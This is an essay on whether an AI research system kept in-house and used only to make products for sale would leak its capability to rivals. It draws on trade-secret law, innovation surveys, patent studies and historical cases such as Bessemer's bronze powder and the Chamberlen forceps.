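# Process secrecy, product secrecy, and whether AI used only in-house leaks its capability

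## The question and the terms it needs

Process secrecy means hiding how a firm makes a product while selling the product itself. Product secrecy means hiding what the product is or how it works, which is harder because buyers can take it apart. Innovation economists, drawing largely on surveys of firms, have long held that a new process is easier to keep secret than a new product. An AI system that does research is a process in this sense, so its owner could use it only in-house and sell the drugs, chips or designs it produces. Would this keep rivals from gaining the same capability, and for how long?

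Suppose a company called Tarnwell owns an AI system that designs drugs. Tarnwell's scientists give the system a disease, the system proposes molecules, the company's laboratory tests the promising ones, and a few pass clinical trials and reach pharmacies. Tarnwell sells the drugs to anyone with a prescription, but it does not rent out the system, license it, or run it on other people's problems. Suppose a rival then buys every drug Tarnwell has ever sold and analyses each one. What has the rival learned?

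It has learned what the molecules are and, patents aside, can probably make them. Whether it has learned anything about finding the next one is much less clear. Each drug is an artifact, a finished output of research. Tarnwell most wants to keep its research capability, the ability to continue producing new artifacts. Here that capability lies in the AI system, its data and computers, and the procedures the staff use to run it.

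### Products, processes and secrets

Statistical offices that survey firms about innovation usually take their definitions from the OECD's *Oslo Manual 2018* (2018). A product innovation is a new or improved good or service that the firm has put on the market and that differs significantly from what it offered before. A business process innovation is a new or improved process that the firm has brought into use and that differs significantly from its earlier processes. Tarnwell's new heart drug is a product innovation, and a cheaper way of pressing it into tablets is a process innovation.

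Like the tablet press, the AI system is a process, though less obviously so. The 2018 edition of the manual added a category for new ways of developing products, and its examples include high-throughput screening (testing very large numbers of compounds quickly) and the use of gene editing to develop pharmaceuticals. A system that designs drugs for its owner fits that category. The OECD describes business processes as services for which the firm itself is the customer, and points out that digital technology lets firms sell their processes as services. If Tarnwell opened its system to paying users, the same software would become a product. Tarnwell's policy therefore has two parts. Internal-only use means that the company runs the system itself and gives outsiders no access. Selling only outputs means that it sells the artifacts.

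The law gives such a policy some support. Under the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), technical or business information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. Tarnwell's record of every molecule that failed would qualify if the company guards it.

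The US Supreme Court case *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974) is an example of process secrecy. Harshaw, a chemical company, made synthetic crystals for detecting radiation. It began research in 1949 with a crystal less than two inches across. By 1966, after spending more than $1 million, it could grow a 17-inch crystal, which nobody had done before. It kept parts of the method secret. Former employees formed or joined a competitor, Bicron, which started in August 1969 and had its own 17-inch crystal about eight months later. The trial court barred them from using or disclosing 20 of the 40 secrets that Harshaw claimed, and the appeals court found that the former employees had brought the process information with them.

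Harshaw would have had no case if Bicron had worked out the process by buying crystals and studying them. Trade secret law protects against theft and breach of confidence, but not against independent invention or reverse engineering, which the Court described as "starting with the known product and working backward to divine the process". The American Bar Association's *Reverse Engineering* (2017), part of a handbook for lawyers, describes the same practice with a different emphasis, as an observer examining an item, discerning how it works, and making a duplicate or something better without seeing the plans. Courts accept this even when the maker used trade secrets to build the item.

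The difference between those two descriptions matters for Tarnwell. A rival that identifies the molecule and copies it has succeeded in the handbook's sense. In the Court's sense, it must still work backward to the process, and a drug has at least two processes, the chemistry that manufactures it and the research that found it. Even the first can be expensive to recover. Fromer (2014), in *A Legal Tangle of Secrets and Disclosures in Trade*, discusses *Tabor v. Hoffman*, an old dispute over a pump. Tabor had made thirty-six patterns for the pump's parts, and he said that getting them right had taken a great deal of study, labour and money. People who bought the pump did not get the patterns, which stayed in the workshop.

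### Weights, queries and distillation

Three more terms come from AI. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines them as parameters, adjusted repeatedly during training, that represent the strength of the connections between nodes in a neural network. They are the closest thing Tarnwell has to Harshaw's notebook, but a notebook needs a skilled reader, whereas a thief who copies the weights can run the model with suitable computers, the code and a description of the model's architecture.

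Query access is the ability to ask a system one's own questions and see its answers. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) describes the usual commercial arrangement as a closed model, in which the user types in text, a hidden procedure processes it, and text comes back. Someone with a chatbot account has query access but not the weights. Tarnwell's customers have neither, so a patient can take the heart drug but cannot ask the system for a molecule to treat a different disease. Bengio and colleagues describe a range of options for releasing a model, from fully closed models that only the owner uses, through hosted access, to weights that anyone can download. Tarnwell's system is fully closed.

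Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's ability. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a briefing from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, calls the two models teacher and student. AI companies routinely distill their own models to get smaller, cheaper versions. Outsiders do it too, often in breach of the developer's terms. A rival with query access to Tarnwell's system might give it a hundred thousand chemistry problems, store the replies and train a model on them. According to the briefing, how much the student learns depends partly on how many outputs the rival can collect and how much computing power it has for training. The rival can also choose the problems, whereas a buyer of finished drugs cannot, and sees only the few answers that Tarnwell decided to sell, which may or may not be enough to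 train on.

### Why the answer bears on monopoly

Past technological leads eroded partly because rivals could study what the leader sold. According to the OECD, many innovations start with a firm buying, imitating or modifying products, equipment or methods that other organisations already use. Patents slow this down by giving the inventor a right to exclude others for a limited term (17 years when the Court decided *Kewanee*). In return, the inventor must publish a description good enough for a skilled person to make and use the invention. A secret process needs no publication, and it can stay exclusive indefinitely if sales do not reveal it and nobody steals it or invents it again.

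AI companies have not enjoyed leads of that kind. Models with downloadable weights catch up with closed systems in only a few months, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026). But many of those closed systems were on sale, so outsiders could query them, measure them and train on their answers. Researchers were also publishing and changing employers. It is hard to say how much of the catching-up came from access to the systems. If an owner ended that access, knowledge could still spread through publications and job moves.

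An AI system that can do AI research is also likely to be worth more to its owner than an ordinary secret process, because it can help build its successor, while a better way of growing crystals does little to help find the next improvement. Delaney and Acharya (2025) argue in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that a company with sole use of such a system has every reason to guard it, since selling access would give competitors the same acceleration. They add that the same ability makes the system more attractive to steal.

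### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at a leading AI company, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits. Among other things, the interviewers asked whether organisations would deploy AI systems that could significantly accelerate AI research, or keep them internal.

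Of the twenty people who addressed this clearly, ten expected the labs to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, three of them because they thought companies would differ. "Internal" generally meant withheld from the public and from commercial customers, though not necessarily from governments. In the paper's abstract, the figure is 17 of 25 expecting such systems to be "increasingly reserved for internal use" at companies or governments. The two counts are hard to reconcile, since even the ten and the six mixed answers add up to only sixteen. The count of ten is safer because it rests on a stated sorting of each answer.

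The most common reason for expecting secrecy, mentioned in 12 transcripts, was competitive advantage, because a lab that sells a tool for faster research speeds up its competitors. Ten transcripts mentioned scarce computing power, since chips that serve customers cannot also run the lab's own experiments. One former employee of a leading AI company estimated that $100,000 of computing might do $1,000,000 worth of a researcher's work. Six raised the worry that capabilities would spread. One interviewee, a PhD student, predicted that labs would train a large model and never release it, partly because release "risks distillation", and would instead distil it themselves into cheaper models for customers. Customers could then query a weaker model derived from the large one, but not the large one itself.

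On the other side, labs' need for money came up in ten transcripts as a reason to doubt secrecy. A startup founder thought outsiders overrate the chance of secrecy because labs have to raise "another $20 billion every year" and show investors growing revenue. In seven transcripts, people said the government might step in to stop a company hoarding such a system, and one researcher at a leading lab imagined an FBI raid. Differences in business model and culture came up in six. In three, people doubted that a lab could keep its lead even if it tried, because of staff changing jobs, espionage, and other people making the same discovery.

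The argument most relevant to Tarnwell came up in only four transcripts. AI labs know little about most fields other than AI, so they may earn more by selling the capability to people who know those fields. Tarnwell avoids this problem because it is already a drug company. The owner of a general research system who wanted to sell only outputs would have to become a drug company, a chip company and many others, or find partners and somehow keep them from accessing the system.

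The numbers are weak evidence for a forecast. The sample was small and not random, one person developed the themes, and an AI model sorted the transcripts into "internal", "public" and in between. The interviewees were also thinking about AI research, where a lab can profit from its system without selling the system's outputs. The interviews do establish that people close to the work took withholding seriously in 2025 and had commercial reasons for it.

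By late 2026, people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to stop releasing their most advanced models and reserve them for internal use, according to Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which drew on more than two dozen sources. Their main reason was safety, which hardly figured in the interviews. One option was to keep the models inside and give outsiders access through products in science, mathematics and business, which is close to Tarnwell's policy. In a small example from mathematics, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Outsiders can read the proof but cannot query the model that helped find it.

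Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between internal and public models to widen by default. Preparing a model for the public takes safeguards, legal work and extra training, which slows a lab racing to build the next one, and the revenue from today's model looks small beside the gain from building the next one first. He fears that power will concentrate in the leading company, and proposes barring labs from using a model to build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days.

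Patel's fear is about monopoly, while the interviewees' remark about distillation is about leakage, and the two need separate answers. The capability leaks if someone outside Tarnwell becomes able to do what its system does because of something that got out of Tarnwell, whether a drug, an answer, an employee or a file. The monopoly lasts as long as nobody else can do it, for whatever reason. If a rival builds an equally good system from published research and its own data, the monopoly ends without a leak. A leak can also leave the monopoly intact. A thief might copy the weights but have too few computers to run the model at scale and no laboratory to test what it proposes. If Tarnwell trains a better system before the thief finds both, the capability has leaked but nobody else can match Tarnwell's best system. Proof that pills reveal nothing about the system that designed them would therefore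 settle one route of leakage, but it would not show whether someone else was building an equally good system.

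## What surveys of firms found about secrecy for products and processes

Economists cannot count the processes that firms keep secret, so most of what they know about how well secrecy works comes from surveying industrial research managers. The best-known survey is the Yale survey of 1983, whose results Levin, Klevorick and colleagues published in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (1987). They sent questionnaires to senior research managers at publicly traded American manufacturers and received replies from 650 managers in 130 lines of business, such as cosmetics, drugs and pumps. They asked what was typical in the industry, so that managers could answer without revealing their own company's policy.

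The managers rated ways of protecting a new production process or a new product from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). Secrecy averaged 4.31 for processes and 3.57 for products. With so many replies, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the averages cover very different industries. Excluding the top and bottom fifths of industries, industry averages ranged from 3.3 to 5.0 for processes and from 2.7 to 4.1 for products. Secrecy could therefore work better for products in one industry than for processes in another.

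Levin and colleagues thought that a process is easier to hide than a product, and that firms also have more desire to hide it. A firm wants to advertise a new product and get it to customers, who can then examine it, but it has no similar reason to show how it makes the product. For example, doctors will not prescribe Tarnwell's heart drug without knowing what it is and does, but they don't need to know which software proposed the molecule.

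The managers also rated ways of learning about a rival's technology. Taking the rival's product apart scored 4.83 for learning about new products and 4.07 for new processes. The scores for hiring, licences, patents, publications and conversations with the rival's staff each differed by 0.13 or less between products and processes. In these ratings, a process is safer mainly because it is harder to work out from the product sold, and the advantage is modest. A score of 4.07 is about the middle of the scale, level with publications and technical meetings, so the managers evidently thought that an engineer who takes a product apart learns a fair amount about how the rival made it.

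### What else protects a process

A rating on a seven-point scale is hard to interpret, since one manager's 4 may be another's 5. Cohen, Nelson and Walsh wanted something closer to a count. In their 1994 Carnegie Mellon survey, reported in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000), they asked managers of American manufacturing research laboratories what share of their innovations over the previous three years each kind of protection had effectively protected. Managers chose among five bands, from under 10% to over 90%, and the researchers averaged the midpoints. Of the 3,240 laboratories they approached, 1,478 replied, and the analysis covers 1,165 of these, leaving out very small businesses.

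| Protection | Levin and colleagues: products (1–7) | Levin and colleagues: processes (1–7) | Cohen and colleagues: products (% of innovations) | Cohen and colleagues: processes (% of innovations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 3.57 | 4.31 | 51.00 | 50.59 |
| Lead time (being first) | 5.41 | 5.11 | 52.76 | 38.43 |
| Patents, to prevent copying | 4.33 | 3.52 | 34.83 | 23.30 |
| Sales and service | 5.59 | 4.55 | 42.74 | 30.73 |
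| Moving quickly down the learning curve | 5.09 | 5.02 | not asked | not asked |
| Manufacturing capability | not asked | not asked | 45.61 | 43.00 |

In the Carnegie Mellon results, the gap between products and processes in how well secrecy protects them has disappeared. The two figures differ by less than half a point, and each has a standard error of about one point. Cohen and colleagues still rightly call secrecy the most effective protection for processes, because the other methods score lower. Lead time falls by 14 points between products and processes, and patents and sales efforts each fall by about 12. Manufacturing capability falls least, but for processes it is still more than seven points below secrecy. Firms with a new process therefore rely on secrecy partly because the alternatives are weaker.

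The Yale managers also saw processes as harder to protect than products. In 34 of the 130 industries, no method of protecting processes averaged above 5 out of 7, compared with 11 industries for products. The drug industry was one of the 34. Its managers rated product patents 6.5, the highest figure among the industries with many replies, and process patents 4.9.

Secrecy ranked much higher for products in 1994 than in 1983. Cohen and colleagues compared the rankings of protections in 33 industries covered by both surveys, using only the larger firms from the 1994 survey because the Yale sample had few small ones. Secrecy ranked first or second for products in none of these industries in 1983 and in 24 of them in 1994. For processes, the count rose from 12 to 31. Cohen and colleagues did not know what caused the change, but suggested that stiffer competition may have led firms to value secrecy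 more, since it is cheap and quick to increase. They doubted that the wording of the questions explained it. Japanese managers who answered the same questions at about the same time ranked secrecy last among the major protections. In a small American survey in 1995, which used a scale like Yale's, secrecy ranked just behind lead time.

Timing may also partly explain the high figure for products. Cohen and colleagues note that a firm may keep a product secret until launch, then rely on patents, marketing or its head start. A manager could reasonably count that product as protected by secrecy, even though buyers can take it apart after launch. The survey did not separate the periods before and after launch, so if many managers answered this way, the 51% for products is weak evidence of how well secrecy protects what is in a product once it is on sale. Secrecy can continue to protect a process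 after launch.

The percentages also give every innovation equal weight. Cohen and colleagues point out that secrecy might protect only 10% of a firm's innovations but 90% of their total value. Tarnwell's AI system would count the same as its new tablet press.

### Differences between industries

In the Carnegie Mellon survey, the old rule that secrecy works better for processes than for products holds strongly in some industries and is reversed in others. Drug laboratories reported that secrecy was effective for 53.57% of their product innovations and 68.13% of their process innovations. For makers of communications equipment, the figures were 47.21% and 35.30%. Secrecy was also more effective for processes in basic chemicals and plastic resins, and for products in machine tools and general-purpose machinery. Semiconductors showed almost no difference (60.00% for products, 57.50% for processes).

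One possible reason is that a chemical company's advantage often lies in how it makes a substance that rivals can already identify, while an equipment maker's advantage lies more in the design. That would not explain why makers of electronic components rated secrecy about 12 points more effective for processes than for products. The averages for single industries are also imprecise. Only 49 drug laboratories and 34 makers of communications equipment answered the product questions, so each of their averages is uncertain by roughly five points. Cohen and colleagues warn that laboratories within an industry often disagreed widely.

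The drug figures are somewhat encouraging for Tarnwell. Secrecy scored much higher than patents for drug processes (68% against 36%) and about the same for the drugs themselves (54% against 50%). But when the managers answered about processes, they were presumably thinking mostly of ways to synthesise and manufacture a compound, since that is what a process innovation usually meant in a drug firm in 1994.

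### More recent surveys

Newer surveys confirm that firms value secrecy, but they are less useful for comparing products with processes. *Importance of types of intellectual property protections to companies*, from the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, gives 2022 figures for companies that carry out or fund research and development. Trade secrets were "very important" to 45.5% of them, and utility patents, which cover how an invention works, were "very important" to 28.1%. The gap was narrow among drug companies, at 64.7% to 59.2%, and wide among makers of communications equipment, at 60.6% to 40.6%.

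The closest match to Tarnwell's AI system may be firms that sell scientific research and development services, since they do much the same work. Among these firms, 55.6% called trade secrets very important and 46.6% said so of utility patents. Biotechnology research firms valued patents at least as highly as secrecy, with 56.3% calling patents very important and 53.1% saying so of trade secrets. The agency did not ask whether the secrets concerned products, manufacturing or ways of doing research, so the figures don't show whether a research method is easier to hide than a molecule.

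Searle (2021) reviewed the evidence for the UK Intellectual Property Office in *The economic and innovation impacts of trade secrets*. Among UK firms that develop new products and processes, 70% use trade secrets to protect them, and firms tend to prefer patents for products and trade secrets for processes. Searle also warns that some surveys get few replies because firms dislike describing their secrecy strategy, or even admitting that they have secrets, in case the answer helps a competitor.

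That reluctance would make secrecy look less common than it is. The surveys may also overstate how well secrecy works. A manager often can't tell that a rival has learned a secret, since the rival has no reason to announce it, and so may rate secrecy as effective after it has failed. Nobody can say from the questionnaires alone which bias is larger.

Mezzanotti and Simcoe found in *Innovation and Appropriability* that larger firms, on average, do much more to protect their intellectual property, and that differences in the kind of research they do cannot easily explain the gap. A large company and a small one with the same process may therefore have different chances of hiding it.

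### How long a secret lasts

*How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (Edwin Mansfield, 1985) used data from 100 American firms to estimate how long secrets last. Rivals generally learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. The detailed nature and operation of a new product or process generally leaked out within about a year. Rivals could not have learned of a development decision by buying and examining a product, so they must have learned of it in other ways.

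The one-year figure covers products and processes together. Davison (2022) reports Mansfield's medians for each in *Knowledge Spillovers of Products and Processes*. Rivals learned the nature and operation of a new product in 6 to 12 months, and of a new process in 12 to 18 months. New processes therefore stayed secret roughly half a year longer than new products. That is a real advantage, though a drug or a chip can take more than half a year to reach the market.

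Levin and colleagues asked managers in the Yale survey how long a competitor would need to copy an innovation well enough to have a significant effect on the market, and what the copying would cost as a share of the innovator's research spending. The table shows how many industries had a median answer within each time or cost limit for unpatented innovations.

| Median answer in the industry | Processes | Products |
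|---|---|---|
| Typical innovation copied within a year | 74 of 129 | 85 of 129 |
| Major innovation copied within three years | 106 of 129 | 114 of 129 |
| Typical innovation copied for half the original cost or less | 51 of 127 | 67 of 127 |
| Major innovation copied for three quarters of the original cost or less | 70 of 127 | 76 of 127 |

The managers judged products slightly quicker and cheaper to copy than processes, but Levin and colleagues describe the two distributions as very similar. The difference disappears for patented major innovations. The managers also thought that about as many firms could copy a process as could copy a product, typically three to five for a major innovation.

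Managers rated secrecy as more effective for processes than for products, yet they did not say that processes take much longer to copy. The two views are compatible if a rival can match a process without learning the secret. A firm that knows roughly what a competitor's factory achieves can set its own engineers to work on the same problem, and the Yale managers gave independent research the highest average rating of any way of learning about a rival's technology. Levin and colleagues also found that the time and cost of copying had little connection with how well any protection other than patents worked.

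### Evidence from patents

Surveys record what managers believe, while patents give some evidence of what firms do. Two studies by economists have used patents to compare products with processes.

Davison began with just over a million patents that the US patent office granted to publicly traded American manufacturers between 1980 and 2015. A patent's claims define what it protects. Davison sorted the claims of about 14,000 patents by hand and trained a computer model to sort the rest. A claim counts as a product if it covers something the firm sells and includes nothing about how to make it. All other claims count as processes, including those on machines that a firm builds for its own use. For instance, the memory-chip maker Micron holds a patent on a memory cell, which is a product, and another on an apparatus for heating and cooling chips during manufacture, which is a process.

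If products reveal more, other inventors should build on them more often and sooner. Davison measured this by citations, the references a patent makes to earlier patents. Among 875,364 patents, and allowing for differences between firms and years, product patents received about 19% more citations than process patents. Most of the difference remained after adjusting for each patent's estimated market value and how much it claimed. When outside firms cited a patent, they cited product patents about 3% sooner, roughly two months out of an average of five years. Firms also cited their own process patents relatively more often.

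The evidence is less clear when Davison tracks wording instead of citations. This test finds pairs of keywords that no earlier patent had combined and checks whether later patents reuse them. Contrary to the paper's abstract, its results show that other patents reused new pairs from product patents about 5% less often than those from process patents, and no sooner. A third test compares a firm's patenting with research spending by firms working on similar technology. A firm tended to patent more when those firms' stock of product research grew, and less when their stock of process research grew. The result held when Davison used only the changes in spending that tax credits caused.

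Davison's citation result is an imperfect measure of leakage. In an earlier survey that Davison discusses, only 38% of inventors said they had learned of the invention their patent cited before or during their own work, and about a third had never heard of it until the survey arrived. Davison's data also cover only processes that their owners chose not to hide, since a patent publishes the invention. The National Science Board's *Intellectual Property Measures in Context* (2026) warns more generally that patents do not represent all inventions, and that many valuable ones on the market have none. Davison's gap may therefore have less to do with secrecy than with usefulness, since a firm often designs a process around its own plant and outsiders may have little use for it.

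The processes that firms choose to hide matter most for Tarnwell, but nobody can observe them directly. Ganglmair and Reimers looked for indirect evidence of them in *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation* (2019, revised 2024). If the law makes secrecy safer, some inventors who would have patented should stop doing so, and the drop should be larger for processes if those are easier to hide.

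Ganglmair and Reimers tested this using changes in American state law. In 1979 a national body published a model law, the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, which states adopted at different times between 1981 and 2018. In most of them it strengthened the protection of secrets. Ganglmair and Reimers measured protection with an existing index that scores each state from 0 to 1, on which the act raised the average state by 0.42. They used 1.45 million patents whose American inventors and owners were all in one state, so that they knew which state's law applied. They asked whether patenting within each field of technology fell as a state's protection rose, compared with the same field in other states.

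Patenting fell, mostly for processes. A one-point rise on the index was associated with 11.9% fewer process patents and 1.4% fewer product patents, though the fall in product patents was not statistically distinguishable from zero. For a state with the average rise, the estimated drop in process patents is about 5%. A different statistical model, better suited to fields with very few patents, gives larger falls for a one-point rise, about 23% for process patents and 7.5% for product patents. Patenting in the adopting states showed no systematic trend in the years just before adoption, which makes it less likely that an earlier trend caused the drop.

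The effect was strongest for individual inventors and small firms, and much stronger in chemicals, drugs and materials than in electronics and machinery. Ganglmair and Reimers expected the difference between industries, because one patent or one secret can often cover a whole chemical invention, while a complicated device usually needs both kinds of protection. Drug companies seem to be among the firms that do choose between a patent and secrecy.

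They read the fall in process patents as a move into secrecy, which is reasonable, but they could not see the secrets themselves. In principle, firms could instead have been inventing fewer processes, although earlier research found that stronger trade-secret law raises spending on research. The result also shows what inventors chose, not how well the choice worked out. An inventor may choose secrecy because a patent on a hidden process is hard to enforce, and still lose the secret within two years.

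### From factories to a research system

The researchers never tested whether any of these numbers apply to Tarnwell's AI system. The Yale questionnaire asked about production processes, and managers had in mind innovations like a better way to refine copper or grow a crystal. People ran those processes and took the know-how with them when they changed jobs. An AI system might be safer in that respect if fewer employees understand how it works, though a thief could copy its weights.

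These speeds may not apply to AI either. Mansfield's 12 to 18 months and the Yale estimates of copying time describe human engineers catching up with other human engineers. A rival with capable AI systems might do the same work faster, but Tarnwell's system might also improve faster than a factory process did. The old figures don't show which effect would be larger.

The managers' answers are evidence against treating a process as permanently safe. In 84 of the 129 industries, the median manager thought a competitor would need one to three years to match a major unpatented new process. Managers in only four industries typically thought a timely match was impossible.

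## Why some inventions reveal themselves when sold and others do not

Whether a secret survives a sale depends on the invention's visibility, meaning how much an outsider can learn about it by examining what its owner sells. Processes are less visible than products on average, which is why Ganglmair and Reimers could use them as a stand-in for inventions that are hard to see. But buyers learn very little from some products, and some processes leave traces in the goods. Knowing whether a secret concerns a product or a process is therefore not enough to predict whether it will survive. In the Carnegie Mellon survey, makers of machine tools reported that secrecy protected their products better than their processes, and drug companies reported the opposite.

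### Self-disclosing and non-self-disclosing inventions

Law professor Katherine Strandburg introduced the terms "self-disclosing" and "non-self-disclosing" in *What Does the Public Get?* (2004) and developed them in *Users as Innovators* (2008). An invention is self-disclosing if its owner cannot profit from it without showing competitors enough to copy it. It is non-self-disclosing if the owner can profit from it and still keep it as a trade secret, either by using it in private, as most manufacturers do with their processes, or by selling it inside a product that is hard to reverse-engineer. Selling it this way is a form of product secrecy, which is the weaker kind of secrecy under the old rule.

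Strandburg also counts an invention as self-disclosing only if the inventor's head start is too short to earn back the cost of inventing it. Suppose a rival needs two years to copy a new pump and the maker earns back its research spending in one. Anyone can take the pump apart, but by this definition it is not self-disclosing, because the copies arrive too late to deter the inventor. This threshold suits Strandburg's purpose of working out when inventors need patents. Tarnwell wants to stay ahead as well as earn its money back, so it also has to care about a rival who catches up after the system has paid for itself.

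Strandburg distinguishes whether an invention is visible from whether its inventor sells it or uses it. The same firm often sells some inventions and uses others. A widget maker sells its improved widgets as widely as it can and keeps its improved way of making them to itself, as Tarnwell does with its AI system. Combining the two distinctions gives four cases, and the examples in the bottom row are Strandburg's.

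| | Outsiders can learn it easily | Outsiders cannot learn it easily |
|---|---|---|
| **The inventor sells it** | A pump that buyers can take apart | A drink made to a secret recipe |
| **The inventor uses it** | A change to sports equipment that companions can see, or a new way of taking payment from customers | A manufacturing process, or a back-office method |

Using an invention instead of selling it can still reveal it. Strandburg gives the example of a cooking technique, which a chef can keep secret by keeping people out of the kitchen, but not among chefs who build their reputations by showing each other what they can do. Tarnwell's system belongs in the bottom right of the table only while Tarnwell runs it privately. If Tarnwell let customers ask it their own questions, it would move to the top row, and how much they could learn about it would depend on what the answers revealed.

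Inventors also give away secrets they could have kept, so low visibility makes secrecy possible but does not guarantee it. Strandburg draws on studies in which people who invented things for their own use often revealed them freely, to build a reputation or because others did the same in return. Even competitors sometimes share, especially when each would probably solve the problem anyway and sharing avoids duplicating the research.

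### Bronze powder, forceps and biologic drugs

Henry Bessemer funded his famous steelmaking work partly with profits from bronze powder, a finely divided brass used in gold paint. In the early 1840s he bought some in London for seven shillings an ounce, far more than the metal in it was worth, because workers in Nuremberg made it by hand. He studied the powder under a microscope and eventually built steam-driven machines to make it. He ordered the parts from several engineering firms so that none would see the whole design, and he let only a few trusted people, mostly relatives, into the works. Anyone could buy the powder, but the machines stayed secret for decades. Much of this comes from Bessemer's autobiography, so the story may be neater than the events were.

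Writers usually cite Bessemer, rightly, as an example of successful process secrecy. A patent would have required him to describe his machines, and he would have struggled to prove that a competitor's powder came from copies of them. But the Nuremberg makers also sold only powder, and that did not protect them from Bessemer. He learned what he had to make by examining their powder, and he knew from its price that a cheaper method would be profitable. He then found a way to make much the same powder without copying their hand method, which let him undercut them.

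The Chamberlens, a Huguenot family who came to England in the sixteenth century, sold deliveries but kept the instrument they used secret. Several generations of them attended difficult births with obstetric forceps, a pair of curved blades for drawing out a stuck baby, which other practitioners did not have. According to tradition, they brought the forceps in a large closed box, sent the family out of the room and kept the mother from seeing what they were doing. Historians disagree about which Chamberlen invented the forceps and when, but the family seems to have kept the secret for more than a century. Other practitioners published accounts of forceps in the 1730s.

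A competent metalworker could have copied the forceps after one good look, so if the Chamberlens had sold them, the secret would probably have ended quickly. Instead, they kept the forceps and charged for deliveries. Bruises on a baby's head might have shown that somebody had used an instrument, but not how to build one. Of the historical examples, the Chamberlens' is the closest to internal-only use, because the family kept a capability to itself and sold only its results. Their secret was also easier to protect than Tarnwell's system would be, because a few relatives with a shared income can keep quiet more easily than a company's staff.

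A biologic drug partly reveals how its manufacturer made it. Manufacturers produce these large molecules, usually proteins, by growing genetically modified cells in tanks and purifying what the cells make. The cells attach sugars to the protein in a pattern that depends on the type of cell, the nutrients, the temperature and other conditions. Small amounts of the cells' own proteins also remain in the drug after purification.

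Companies that make biosimilars, which are close copies of biologic drugs, rely on this evidence. They buy many batches of the original, measure the sugars and other features, and adjust their own cells and conditions until their product falls within the same range. In 2011, scientists at Sandoz, a biosimilar manufacturer, tested batches of three biologics that any licensed buyer could obtain and reported that the sugar patterns had changed abruptly. They concluded that the manufacturers had altered their processes.

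They could not work out the whole recipe, though. Many combinations of cells and conditions give similar patterns, and the original cells are not in the vial. A biosimilar company still has to develop its own process, which usually takes years, although the traces help its scientists judge when they have come close enough to the original.

### Visibility depends on the examiner's tools

A product can reveal more about how it was made long after it is sold, as measuring instruments improve. Vanillin, the main flavour compound in vanilla, is the same molecule whether it comes from a vanilla pod or a chemical plant, and ordinary chemical tests cannot tell pure samples apart. Instruments that measure the proportions of carbon isotopes, which are carbon atoms of slightly different weights, often can. Bottles sold before these instruments existed therefore already contained evidence of how the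 vanillin was made. But the isotopes would not show how the plant was laid out or what its operators did to keep costs low.

The economic historian Petra Moser found evidence that better tools change what firms try to keep secret. She used the catalogues of nineteenth-century world's fairs, which list both patented and unpatented inventions. Of the British exhibits at the Great Exhibition of 1851 in London, 89% had no patent. Inventors used patents most in industries where rivals could easily reverse-engineer an invention.

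Moser reports in an NBER summary of her research, *Determinants of Creativity and Innovation*, that American inventors used and avoided patents in the same industries as British inventors, although the two countries had very different patent laws. The exhibits from countries without patent laws clustered in a few industries, such as scientific instruments, food processing and chemicals, where inventions were hard to reverse-engineer and secrecy worked well. Both patterns suggest that the choice between patents and secrecy depended more on the type of invention than on the details of the law.

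Secrecy later became less effective in chemicals, as advances such as Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table, published in 1869, made it easier for chemists to work out what a substance contained. Moser finds that the chemical industry then shifted towards patents and that other industries did not. Her comparison between industries rules out causes that would have affected all of them, such as a general fall in the cost of patenting. It does less to rule out other changes within chemistry in the same decades, such as the growth of large dye companies with their own research laboratories.

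Secrecy persisted in the industry even as analysis improved. The new tools made it much harder to hide what a compound was, but analyzing the compound still did not reveal which catalyst, temperature or sequence of steps gave the best yield. This is consistent with how highly drug and chemical laboratories rated process secrecy in 1994.

AI analysis tools may shift the boundary again, partly by making it easier to read the traces that production leaves in a product. The impurities in a tablet, the wiring of a chip and the machine code of a program all contain information about how the product was made, but an expert may need weeks to interpret it. Some secrets are safe only because that work isn't worth an expert's time, and they would be exposed if an AI system could do it in an hour.

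The other way is by helping a rival find a method of its own. Chemists already use software that proposes ways of making a given compound. A better system could propose more routes and plan the experiments to test them. The rival might never find out which route the owner used, but, like Bessemer, it would only need one that worked. This doesn't depend on traces in the product, so the owner cannot prevent it by purifying the product more thoroughly.

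Either kind of help would make Tarnwell's manufacturing chemistry harder to protect. It would do less to expose the AI system if a drug contains little or no evidence of how someone thought of it. If two different research methods would have led to the same molecule, even a perfect analysis of the molecule could not show which one Tarnwell used.

Sellers also have to consider analytical tools that do not exist yet. Tarnwell can change its locks or its staff contracts, but it cannot take back the tablets it has sold. A rival can store a few and test them again in ten years with better instruments. How long a process stays secret therefore depends partly on how good those tools become while the secret is still valuable, which nobody can know on the day of the sale.

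### Selling goods made by a secret process

Without a rule against it, inventors who sell goods but hide the process for making them could profit from the secret for many years. They could then apply for a patent when a competitor came close and get a full patent term as well. American law prevents this with the on-sale bar, which stops inventors from patenting something they put on sale more than a year before they applied.

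The best-known case on secret processes is *Metallizing Engineering* (1946), which concerned a way of preparing worn metal parts so that sprayed metal would stick to them. The inventor had used it commercially, in secret, for more than a year before he applied for a patent, and the appeals court held that he had lost his right to one. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an inventor "must content himself with either secrecy, or legal monopoly". In 1829 the Supreme Court had ruled on similar grounds against inventors who sold hose for years before they patented their way of making it.

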